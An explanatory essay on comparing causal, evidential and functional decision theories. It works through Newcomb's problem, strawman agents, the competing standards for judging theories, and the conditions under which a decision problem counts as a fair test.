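# What makes a decision procedure a fair test case when comparing decision theories

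## Decision theories, decision procedures and decision problems

Decision theory studies which option it is rational to choose, given what the chooser believes and wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians agree on much of it, but they disagree about cases in which a choice is evidence of something it does not cause. Three general accounts compete over these cases: causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and the more recent functional decision theory (FDT). Clear cases of this kind are hard to find in daily life, so most of the argument relies on thought experiments, in which someone describes an imagined agent, puts it into a problem and works out how it fares. A flaw in either the agent or the problem can undermine the comparison.

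### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known of these thought experiments, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, an open one that visibly holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows the setup and the predictor's record.

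| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In both columns the lower row is better by $1,000, which is the argument for taking both boxes. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one option is better than the other whatever the state of the world. The argument for taking one box is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

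Neal also states conditions that most discussions leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent has ample time to think after that, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast and so causally affect the money in the boxes.

### Expected utility, computed in three ways

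A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome; in what follows, dollars stand in for it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

The words "if a" are necessary because an act can change the probability of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed while he compares the two acts, although studying raises it.

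But there is more than one way to read "if a". Toss a coin of unknown bias and see heads: the result makes heads on the next toss more likely in the light of the evidence, and it has no influence whatever on the next toss. An agent's act can stand in the same relation to the state of the world. EDT, CDT and FDT are all theories of expected utility, and they part over which probabilities belong in the sum:

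- **EDT:** choose the act a that maximises E(V | Act = a)
- **CDT:** choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a))
- **FDT:** choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value under the agent's credences (its degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities). The upright bar means "given that". The operator *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an intervention, in which the agent sets one variable in its model of the world, recalculates everything downstream of that variable and leaves the rest unchanged. In the FDT formula, P is the agent's credences and G is a graph of what depends on what.

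Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervening with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we condition on a sensible agent having taken the $1, we infer that she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If we instead intervene, changing her choice from the $100 to the $1 and leaving everything else as it actually is, she ends up $99 poorer.

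In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent conditions on its act, as if it had just learned what it did. Learning that it one-boxed makes it 99% likely that the closed box is full, and learning that it two-boxed makes it 1% likely.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the higher figure as $999,000, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same calculation under FDT.) If the predictor has accuracy R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need not be nearly infallible. Because this threshold is so low, Neal can build Newcomb problems from ordinary statistical patterns, without any science fiction.

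In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent evaluates each act by intervening on it. The act does not causally affect what is in the closed box, so the agent's credence p that the box is full stays the same whichever act it considers.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing at every value of p. The payoffs are $501,000 and $500,000 at p = 0.5, and $11,000 and $10,000 at p = 0.01. A CDT agent who knows that it tends to two-box will assign a low p, since it can see that the predictor will have foreseen this. It expects to leave with little, but still takes both boxes because leaving the $1,000 behind would not help.

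In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, the rule that turns its beliefs and preferences into a choice. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the FDT agent as considering which output of that function would lead to the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent considers which physical act would. The predictor made its forecast by modelling this function, so setting the output to "one box" changes both the act and, with 99% reliability, the forecast. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the FDT agent takes one box.

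These numbers match EDT's, but the FDT agent reaches them for a different reason. It lets the forecast vary with its choice because the forecast depends on what the function returns. If the act and the million were merely correlated, for instance through a shared gene, the agent would hold its credence about the million fixed, as a CDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list how to work out such dependences in general as an open problem.

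The three formulas give the same answer in most everyday choices. They agree whenever the act is correlated with the rest of the world only through its effects, which is why so much of the debate is about predictors, twins and common causes.

### Theory, procedure, decision-point, problem

A decision theory is a general account of which option it is rational to choose, given beliefs and preferences. A decision procedure is a definite rule that takes an agent's beliefs, preferences and options and returns a choice. A decision problem tests a procedure rather than a theory, so the common sentence "CDT loses in Newcomb's problem" is loose. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish three readings of the EDT formula, and only one of them is a procedure: an algorithm that a programmer could write into a machine. The other two are a constraint on the probabilities an agent may use and advice on how to picture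 the options.

One theory can inspire several. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 elaborated a proposal by Robert Stalnaker, computed expected utility from the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took both boxes, the closed one would be full". That works for boxes and runs into trouble with coins. If nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and then the probabilities need not add up to one. David Lewis avoided the difficulty by having the agent spread its credence over "dependency hypotheses", complete accounts of how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does now:

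EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem: "the closed box is full whatever I do" and "it is empty whatever I do". Lewis's sum gives two-boxing the same $1,000 advantage. The versions of CDT make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they can differ in other cases.

EDT has a different kind of gap. Its formula assigns no value to an act that the agent is certain it will not perform, because conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. The procedure that Yudkowsky and Soares write down skips such acts, so an agent who starts out certain of two-boxing will two-box, no matter how much money is at stake. Demski (2026), in *coherent care*, considers an alternative in which the agent takes every available act with at least a tiny probability,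 so none is skipped. Both procedures can reasonably be called EDT. An embarrassing result for one of them counts against the theory only if its defenders have no good reason to prefer the other.

Demski's essay also supplies a tidy way of keeping the remaining notions apart. A decision-point is one moment of choice: the agent's state of belief and preference, together with the options open to it. (For CDT that state has to include beliefs about what causes what.) A decision problem is the whole set-up into which someone places a procedure, including the way the world responds to what the procedure would choose. Written as functions, they are:

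- procedure: decision-point → option
- problem: procedure → outcome

The arrow for a problem may involve chance. A problem can also consult the procedure more than once, at different decision-points, though on Demski's definition it cannot inspect the procedure's inner workings. Newcomb's problem, written out this way, has four steps:

1. Describe the decision-point: an agent who believes the story about the boxes and can take one or both.
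2. Run the procedure on that decision-point and record its choice. With probability 0.99 make this the forecast; otherwise make the opposite choice the forecast.
3. Fill the closed box if the forecast is one-boxing, and leave it empty if not.
4. Run the procedure on the same decision-point again, let the agent act on the result, and pay out.

Any procedure that handles the decision-point can go into this problem, and the average payout follows by arithmetic.

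| Procedure | Value it assigns to one box | Value it assigns to two boxes | Choice | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box | $990,000 |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | two boxes | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box | $990,000 |

The two middle columns give numbers that the agent computes from its own beliefs at the decision-point, while the last column gives what happens when the problem runs. Much of the literature does not consistently distinguish the two. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and that they seldom separate the agent's subjective model from the objective world. He uses one variable for the theory an agent follows and another for the model it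 holds, and embeds both in a description of the actual world. The table cannot settle the further dispute over whether a higher average payout makes an agent more rational.

A small change to the story shows how much evaluating a single decision-point can differ from evaluating the whole problem. Suppose the closed box is transparent too, and the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. When an agent sees two full boxes, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both, because together they are worth $1,001,000 and the million-dollar box alone is worth $1,000,000. Over the whole problem, however, agents who would do this rarely see the million, because the predictor foresees their choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put their average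 winnings at $11,000. An agent who had bound itself beforehand to leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box would average $990,010, of which $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which it finds the box empty and takes the $1,000.

The agent's state contains no mistake when it looks at the two full boxes, and the description of the decision-point is complete. The $11,000 belongs to the problem as a whole, which is what updateless decision theory (UDT) considers. A UDT agent ranks policies, which specify an action for every observation it might make, by their expected utility before it takes any observation into account, and so it leaves the $1,000. Usage of the term "decision problem" varies. Demski notes that philosophers who think of decision theory as the study of good advice typically use it to mean a decision-point.

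### A strawman agent

Suppose a critic tests CDT with the same two boxes but no predictor. After the agent chooses, an attendant puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the agent left the $1,000 alone, and nothing otherwise. The critic's "causal" agent wrongly believes that the attendant tossed a fair coin yesterday and filled the box if it landed heads. It calculates an expected $500,000 for taking only the closed box and $501,000 for taking both, so it takes both and gets $1,000. The critic reports that CDT cost the agent $999,000.

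The agent lost because of its false belief, not because of CDT. If we correct the belief and keep the formula, the agent sees that taking one box causes the million to appear. It then values one box at $1,000,000 and two at $1,000, so it takes one. If we instead keep the false belief and switch the formula to EDT, the agent still computes $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, because a fair coin tossed yesterday is equally likely to have landed heads whichever act the agent chooses. An FDT agent with the same belief gets the same figures, since the coin did not depend on its decision function. All three agents leave with $1,000, so we can't use the test to compare their theories.

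The critic's creature is a strawman agent. It fails because of a flaw that no defender of the theory would accept, so its failure is no evidence about the theory. CDT is an account of what to choose given one's credences, and its defenders never proposed the creature's false credences. Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose CDT, give each agent in their own comparison a model that fits its situation. They remark that we would learn little about an agent's skill at decisions if it believed it was playing checkers when the game was chess. Neal, who favours CDT, makes a similar requirement part of Newcomb's problem itself, in which participants know the set-up and the predictor's accuracy on evidence they rightly find strong. He allows that the occasional participant may be deluded, but thinks the problem loses its interest if most of them are.

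## Choosing the standard by which the theories are judged

Before comparing two decision theories, we need to know what counts as doing better. We can ask which theory gives the best advice to an agent already in a situation, with its beliefs and options fixed, as in Newcomb's problem once the closed box is already full or empty. We can ask which policy is best as judged before the agent observes anything. Or we can ask which agent would be best to build, given the environments it will probably meet, the computing time it will need and how others will react to its design.

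The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez treats guiding an agent to a choice and assessing the agent as different roles for decision theory, according to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The standard we pick makes no difference for most everyday choices, but it determines which theory is judged better in Newcomb's problem.

### The winning act and the winning type of agent

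Suppose 1,000 committed one-boxers and 1,000 committed two-boxers each play Newcomb's problem once, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Find the closed box full | Payout to each of these | Find it empty | Payout to each of these | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 | $1,001,000 | 990 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

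Two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers whose closed box has the same contents. But one-boxers average $979,000 more overall, because nearly all of them have a full closed box and nearly all two-boxers have an empty one. This difference adds $980,000 to the one-boxers' average, and leaving the open box behind subtracts $1,000.

A two-boxer can accept every number in this table and still hold that two-boxing is the winning act, because it earns the extra $1,000. On this view, one-boxers are the winning type of agent, because the million goes to agents of that type. One-boxers doubt that we can separate the act from the type so neatly, since the predictor is forecasting the act that the agent then performs.

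### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have turned the group averages into an argument against CDT. It is the main argument for one-boxing in Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, as Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, explains. Ahmed and his fellow philosopher Huw Price set it out roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
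2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.
5. If everyone knows that the option CDT calls irrational does better on average, it is rational to take that option.

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer on average but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Lewis (1981) replied that he and his fellow two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper, who had concluded that irrational people do better when a good predictor rewards irrationality.

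Irrationality can be rewarded. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on a dispute between the philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit, describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a low threshold. People below the threshold would be better off, but nobody would conclude that they reason well. Gauthier nevertheless held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, which Parfit denied.

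One-boxers answer that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the demon, fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whether that person follows EDT, follows FDT, or always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Calling this a reward for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. I think this answer shows that Lewis's reply can't support CDT on its own. It doesn't refute CDT, because the dominance argument gives two-boxers a separate reason to call one-boxing irrational.

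The next dispute is over which people to compare. In *Riches and Rationality*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow presents the two sides as a dialogue between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Erica admits that she would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both, but maintains that she chose well. Chloe objects that Erica had more money in front of her, and that a fair comparison would put them in the same circumstances. Erica can reply that their circumstances differed because the predictor foresaw their choices.

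The taunt also creates trouble for EDT. In the version with transparent boxes, its followers do as badly on average as CDT's. A defender of EDT can respond by comparing only agents who have the same evidence. Among those who see a full box, the ones who take both do get $1,000 more. But a defender of CDT can likewise compare only agents whose boxes have the same contents, seen or unseen. So EDT comes out ahead if we compare agents with the same evidence, CDT if we compare agents in the same causal circumstances, and FDT or UDT if we compare everyone who enters the problem. We can't choose among these groupings from the averages alone.

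### The case for judging single acts

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that FDT's defenders have not kept track of what they are evaluating. A theory may evaluate acts, characters, rules or dispositions, and MacAskill calls whatever it evaluates its "evaluative focal point". He also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a procedure for deciding. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

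Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT achieves more utility than its rivals. MacAskill collects passages in which they seem to mean different things by this: how well agents who follow FDT do in life, on average if they face one problem repeatedly, or in other possible worlds. He takes their main question to be which procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime. If so, he says, FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, since those theories are criteria for judging acts directly.

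MacAskill also doubts that FDT wins the lifetime contest. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world and on what the parent knows. Suppose a long-dead predictor has filled a box for her. If the parent doesn't know what is inside, the parent should hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If the parent knows and she doesn't, the parent should hope that she follows CDT, because she will then pick up the extra $1,000. And no human brain could carry out any of the three theories' calculations at every moment, so the best procedure to live by would consist mostly of heuristics.

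MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to agents, which he calls global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Under global CDT, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with. MacAskill sees no contradiction, since acts and character are different things. He also proposes a principle for acts, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of its situation and of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle, most vividly in his bomb case. The principle is hard to deny on the advice standard, but anyone who judges policies will want to know how the agent got into that situation.

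Demski suggested to MacAskill that the relevant measure is expected utility according to the agent's prior, meaning its credences before any observation. MacAskill's counterexample is someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but who tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill thinks she should now choose hummus, whatever her prior was. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski replies that a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Suppose her prior gave a 60% chance that she would prefer avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. By her prior, the policy "always avocado" is worth 0.6 and the policy "whichever I turn out to prefer" is worth 1. So if policies are judged by her prior, she should still choose hummus. This standard differs from ordinary advice in problems like the transparent boxes, where what the agent would do on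 seeing something affects what happens when it never sees it.

Wolfgang Schwarz reached a position similar to MacAskill's when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. His *On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed, but this victim has already been blackmailed.

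Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin costs $1,000,000, and he threatens exactly those people he expects to pay. If he is wrong 1% of the time, people who would pay lose $0.99 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000, so paying is both the better act and the better policy. The choice of standard matters only if his error rate is below about one in a million, because refusing then becomes the better policy.

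Schwarz grants that an engineer might reasonably care how often an agent gets blackmailed. But the engineer could build a CDT agent with a strong sense of pride, who would rather take the blackmailer down than submit, and this agent would rarely face blackmail either. Schwarz applies the same idea to a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. If the woman cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own, she counts two years when both stay silent and ten in every other case. Silence is then better for her if the clone stays silent, and no worse if the clone confesses. A contest between engineered agents therefore tests their preferences as well as their decision theories.

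Schwarz would rather compare how the theories fare on many kinds of problem, disregarding how the agent came to face each one. Selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on that test, though he admits he can't prove that his test is the better one. A defender of FDT will object that disregarding this history removes the effects that the policy standard counts.

### One question or several?

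The theories may not compete if they answer different questions. Cole Wyeth defends a version of this view in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, which orders the theories from most to least simplified. Action theory is about choosing the best action, and it treats the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the universe. CDT is an action theory. Policy theory is about choosing the best policy when the environment may have access to the policy itself, as Newcomb's predictor does. FDT is a policy theory, and so are some versions of EDT. EDT can be extended to sequences of choices in two ways, one closer to action theory and the other to policy theory. Agent theory is about choosing the best agent to build as a physical thing, which Wyeth points out may be a boat if the world is about to flood. Wyeth's sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, also includes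 the limits on the agent's computation. Nobody has a general agent theory.

Wyeth thinks that someone designing an agent for a universe full of Newcomb predictors should make it one-box. Wyeth would personally one-box too, but for a causal reason, since there seems to be a 50% chance that Wyeth is the predictor's simulation. Suppose an agent with these odds cares only about the real player's money, and the predictor bases its prediction on the simulation. Taking one box then causes the million to be there if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if it is the real player. One-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even under CDT, and a 0.1% credence in being the simulation would be enough to favor it. So a one-boxing verdict needn't come from the policy standard.

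In a 2026 essay, Demski argues against this division of labour and against MacAskill's. One argument is that a bare description of an agent's beliefs and options can be consistent even if no follower of a given theory could ever be in that position. To notice this, we have to specify how an agent gets into the problem. Once we do that and agree to judge procedures by their average results, we are asking the same question of every theory, and in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem the agent who leaves the $1,000 wins.

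Demski's other argument is based on what an agent is. An agent's decisions should share a purpose, much as an animal's heart, teeth and other parts mostly work together, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another. Act-by-act advice does this in the transparent-boxes problem. Before the predictor looks, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind its later self to leave the $1,000, because binding raises its average winnings by that amount. If unbound, its later self takes both boxes. Demski tentatively suggests testing for this kind of conflict by asking whether some other procedure would be better as judged from at least one of the agent's decision-points and worse as judged from none.

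*Winning isn't enough*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes a principled way to resist the argument from shared purpose. On Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", a person today and the same person tomorrow are different decision-makers. The earlier one should bind the later one if it can, but otherwise the later one has no obligation to it. Demski's own proposal leaves some room for this view, because an agent may care only about the world it turns out to be in. Demski also acknowledges as a drawback of UDT that someone must supply the prior it uses to rank policies, whereas CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present state alone. I find the argument from shared purpose strong for an engineer, who wants one system to pursue one goal, and weaker for an adviser who meets the agent after the boxes have been filled.

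### Why winning does not choose the standard

DiGiovanni and Clifton consider four things "winning" could mean and argue that, under each of them, picking the theory that wins does little to narrow the choice.

Winning could mean never following a plan that is certain to be worse than some alternative. Arguments from this standard show at most that an agent should behave as if it had some credences and utilities and maximised expected utility. They don't show which credences it should have, or that it must calculate with them. Winning could also mean that results approach the best possible over many trials. This standard requires feedback on what the agent cares about, and it doesn't apply to someone who plays Newcomb's problem only once.

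Winning could also mean having a good track record. Past success is a guide only if similar mechanisms will operate next time. Trusting one's gut, for example, may work well for judging people but badly for picking shares. So we need prior beliefs about the mechanisms, and the track record can't justify all of them. Finally, winning could mean recommending the actions that seemed right before we had a theory. DiGiovanni and Clifton object that this standard no longer judges actions by their consequences. They conclude that we also need principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that we accept for reasons other than performance.

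### Arguing from verdicts to theories

Decision theorists commonly hold that a theory should give the right answers in familiar cases. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *How to not do decision theory backwards* that this reverses the order of justification, because it derives the reasons from the conclusion. Someone would make the same mistake if he played a casino game without being able to work out the odds, then argued that he should assign high probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins because it seemed obvious that he should play.

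DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make a subtler version of this mistake. To say "I should choose A" is to claim that decisive reasons for A exist. If the claim is justified, those reasons justify it, and a strong feeling that it is true can't add further support. The feeling can still help us find the reasons, which we should then judge on their merits.

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Most people think that an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke, and the reason seems to be that we shouldn't choose acts merely because they would be good news. Many people also think that an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because the copy is bound to do the same, but that looks like choosing an act for the news it brings. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives both verdicts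 by having the agent think of itself as an algorithm that runs in both itself and its copy. DiGiovanni objects that Levinstein and Soares support this picture mainly by appealing to its verdicts, when they should first ask whether a decision-maker really is an algorithm.

Some people do offer independent support for the picture. In a discussion under *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, one commenter defends it as apparently the only way to make decision theory well defined. On this view, a program that knows its own source code could define the consequences of an act as whatever follows logically from the code's returning that act. The commenter concedes that it is unclear how to extend this to humans, who don't know their own code. Whether or not this argument works, it is the kind DiGiovanni asks for. CDT also has support of this kind. Schwarz points to representation theorems, which derive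 the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on preference.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium think that verdicts about cases deserve more weight. Their method allows us to revise either general principles or judgements about cases until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, which DiGiovanni quotes, treats a judgement about a case as justified if it coheres with the rest of our beliefs after due reflection. Tanja Rechnitzer applies the method to whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. She holds that the judgement that he may do so has considerable credibility of its own, so we can't drop it just to restore consistency. Michael Huemer also gives substantial weight to strong intuitions about cases.

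A defender can add that we may recognise a good choice before we can explain why it is good. DiGiovanni accepts this in principle but doubts that our feelings are reliable guides to reasons that years of reflection have failed to uncover, because we rarely get feedback on those feelings. A measured record of successful guesses would be relevant, but DiGiovanni knows of nobody who has cited one. I think this considerably weakens appeals to a verdict with no stated reason. It doesn't weaken the main arguments about Newcomb's problem, since two-boxers can cite the extra $1,000 and one-boxers can cite the dependence of the forecast on the choice.

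### The standard behind each check

Some checks on a test case make sense under any standard. Others matter only to someone who has already chosen one.

| Check | Standard it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Does the problem reward or punish the procedure itself? | Policy or design. An adviser takes the situation as given, however unfairly it arose. |
| Are the agent's beliefs and preferences coherent, and are its options open to it? | Any of the three. |
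| Would the agent choose to keep its own procedure? | Design, or policy if the agent is choosing a plan for its later selves. |
| Do the agent's beliefs match the frequencies that result from its procedure? | Policy or design. An adviser may still want to help an agent who is mistaken about itself. |
| Does the agent know its own motives? | Advice, if ignorant agents are to count as test cases. A designer can try to build an agent that knows them. |
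| Does the comparison use the strongest form of each theory? | Any of the three, but the version must suit the standard. |
| Does the result depend on deterministic laws or quantum mechanics? | Advice, for what an agent with given beliefs about physics should do. A comparison of average payouts also needs physics that could produce them. |

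## Checking that the problem does not reward or punish the procedure itself

A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent chooses or would choose, not on the reasoning behind the choice. Arbital's *Fair problem class* explains this condition with two offers. The first pays $10 to any agent who picks option X and nothing to an agent who picks Y. The second pays $10 only to an agent who picks X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, so an agent who picks X for the money gets nothing. The second offer is unfair because two agents can make the same choice and receive different payoffs.

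We need this condition when we compare procedures by their average payouts, as the policy and design standards require.

### Any theory can be made to lose

For any decision procedure, we can imagine a mind reader who takes $1,000,000 from everyone who follows it and leaves everyone else alone. If the mind reader fines FDT's followers, they end up $1,000,000 behind CDT's followers, and fining CDT's followers instead reverses the result. We can't use either result to judge which procedure leads to better choices, because nobody's choice affected the fine.

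Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, for this reason, no theory can outperform all its rivals in every setting. Their claim for FDT covers only problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is its behaviour in that problem. They add that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The rule does poorly in most problems, but very well if a predictor pays only its followers. A defender of CDT may say that Newcomb's problem favours EDT and FDT in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as one-boxers usually do, that the predictor responds only to the choice she expects the agent to make.

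We can check their answer by putting the alphabetical agent into Newcomb's problem. If we label the options "one box" and "two boxes", it takes one box and averages $990,000, like the EDT and FDT agents. If we label them "both boxes" and "closed box only", it takes both and averages $11,000, like the CDT agent. It uses the same silly procedure both times, and its payout changes only because its choice does.

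### Act, policy and algorithm

The distinction between rewarding a choice and rewarding an algorithm goes back to Yudkowsky's 2010 work on timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent decides as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it carries out. According to the wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, functional decision theory (FDT) has since replaced TDT.

In that work Yudkowsky classifies problems by their mechanism, meaning the step-by-step rule that produces the payoff. In an action-determined problem, the mechanism uses nothing about the agent except acts it has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, it may also use the agent's choice at any decision, past or future, that the agent definitely faces. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. If the mechanism uses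 anything else about the agent, such as its algorithm, genes or name, the problem belongs to neither class.

Yudkowsky argues that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems, because everything that depends on the agent's choice in these problems comes after the act. So when a defender of CDT calls Newcomb's problem unfair, we can take them to mean that only action-determined problems are fair. This view has some appeal, because we usually hold people responsible for what they have done, not for what someone expects them to do. Yudkowsky replies that the wider class of problems, which includes Newcomb's, uses no extra information about the agent, since the same choices determine the outcome and the mechanism only refers to them earlier.

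Nozick's published version of Newcomb's problem fails the wider test. He specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if he expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent who takes one box because a coin landed heads will therefore usually get nothing, while an agent who makes the same choice by reasoning will usually get $1,000,000. Most later versions drop the footnote or assume that the predictor can foresee the toss.

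A record of past results can't establish that a problem is fair, so we have to look at the problem's mechanism. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people of one genotype ill for a month and people of the other ill for only a day. By coincidence, the few people who have taken B all had the first genotype. The record therefore shows a week of illness for everyone who took A and a month for everyone who took B, as if the choice of vaccine alone determined the outcome. But once people know all this, those with the luckier genotype would be foolish to take A, even though they would do as well as everyone else who takes it.

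Yudkowsky's 2010 test allows a problem's mechanism to depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem fails this test because the predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it full, and an agent who would take both boxes may never see it full. More recent accounts, including Arbital's, let payoffs depend on the agent's whole policy, which also specifies what the agent would do in situations that do not arise.

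A policy contains less information than an algorithm. For example, an algorithm that doubled every expected value would always make the same choices as one that didn't. A problem that gave the two different payoffs would be unfair, even if it never named a decision theory. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* represents a decision algorithm as a function that assigns an expected value to each option in each situation, and notes that under a finer-grained definition, several algorithms could have the same inputs and outputs.

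### An unfinished definition

Yudkowsky and Soares think a general-purpose theory may match or beat all its rivals in fair problems "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized", but they describe an obstacle to formalizing it. Suppose a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent in their examples, is in another room. The copy and each player press one of two buttons, and we fine any player who presses the same button as the copy. The fine depends only on which button a player presses, so players who press the same button get the same result. But Fiona always presses the same button as her copy, so she is always fined, while a CDT or EDT agent may press the other button and avoid the fine.

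This game seems unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another.

A partial remedy is to let a problem refer to whatever procedure the player uses, but never to a particular procedure by name. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, since the predictor forecasts the choice of whoever is playing. In the button game, each player would then have to choose differently from a copy of itself, so every player who chooses without randomness would pay the fine. The remedy is harder to apply to a problem set in a population made up mostly of FDT agents, because replacing the population would change what the problem is about.

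A fair problem's payoffs should also depend only on behaviour in that problem, not on what agents would do in other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She looks only at choices, yet she can reward CDT agents almost as selectively as if she scanned their brains for CDT. The restriction rules her out because Newcomb's problem is not the problem the agents are in.

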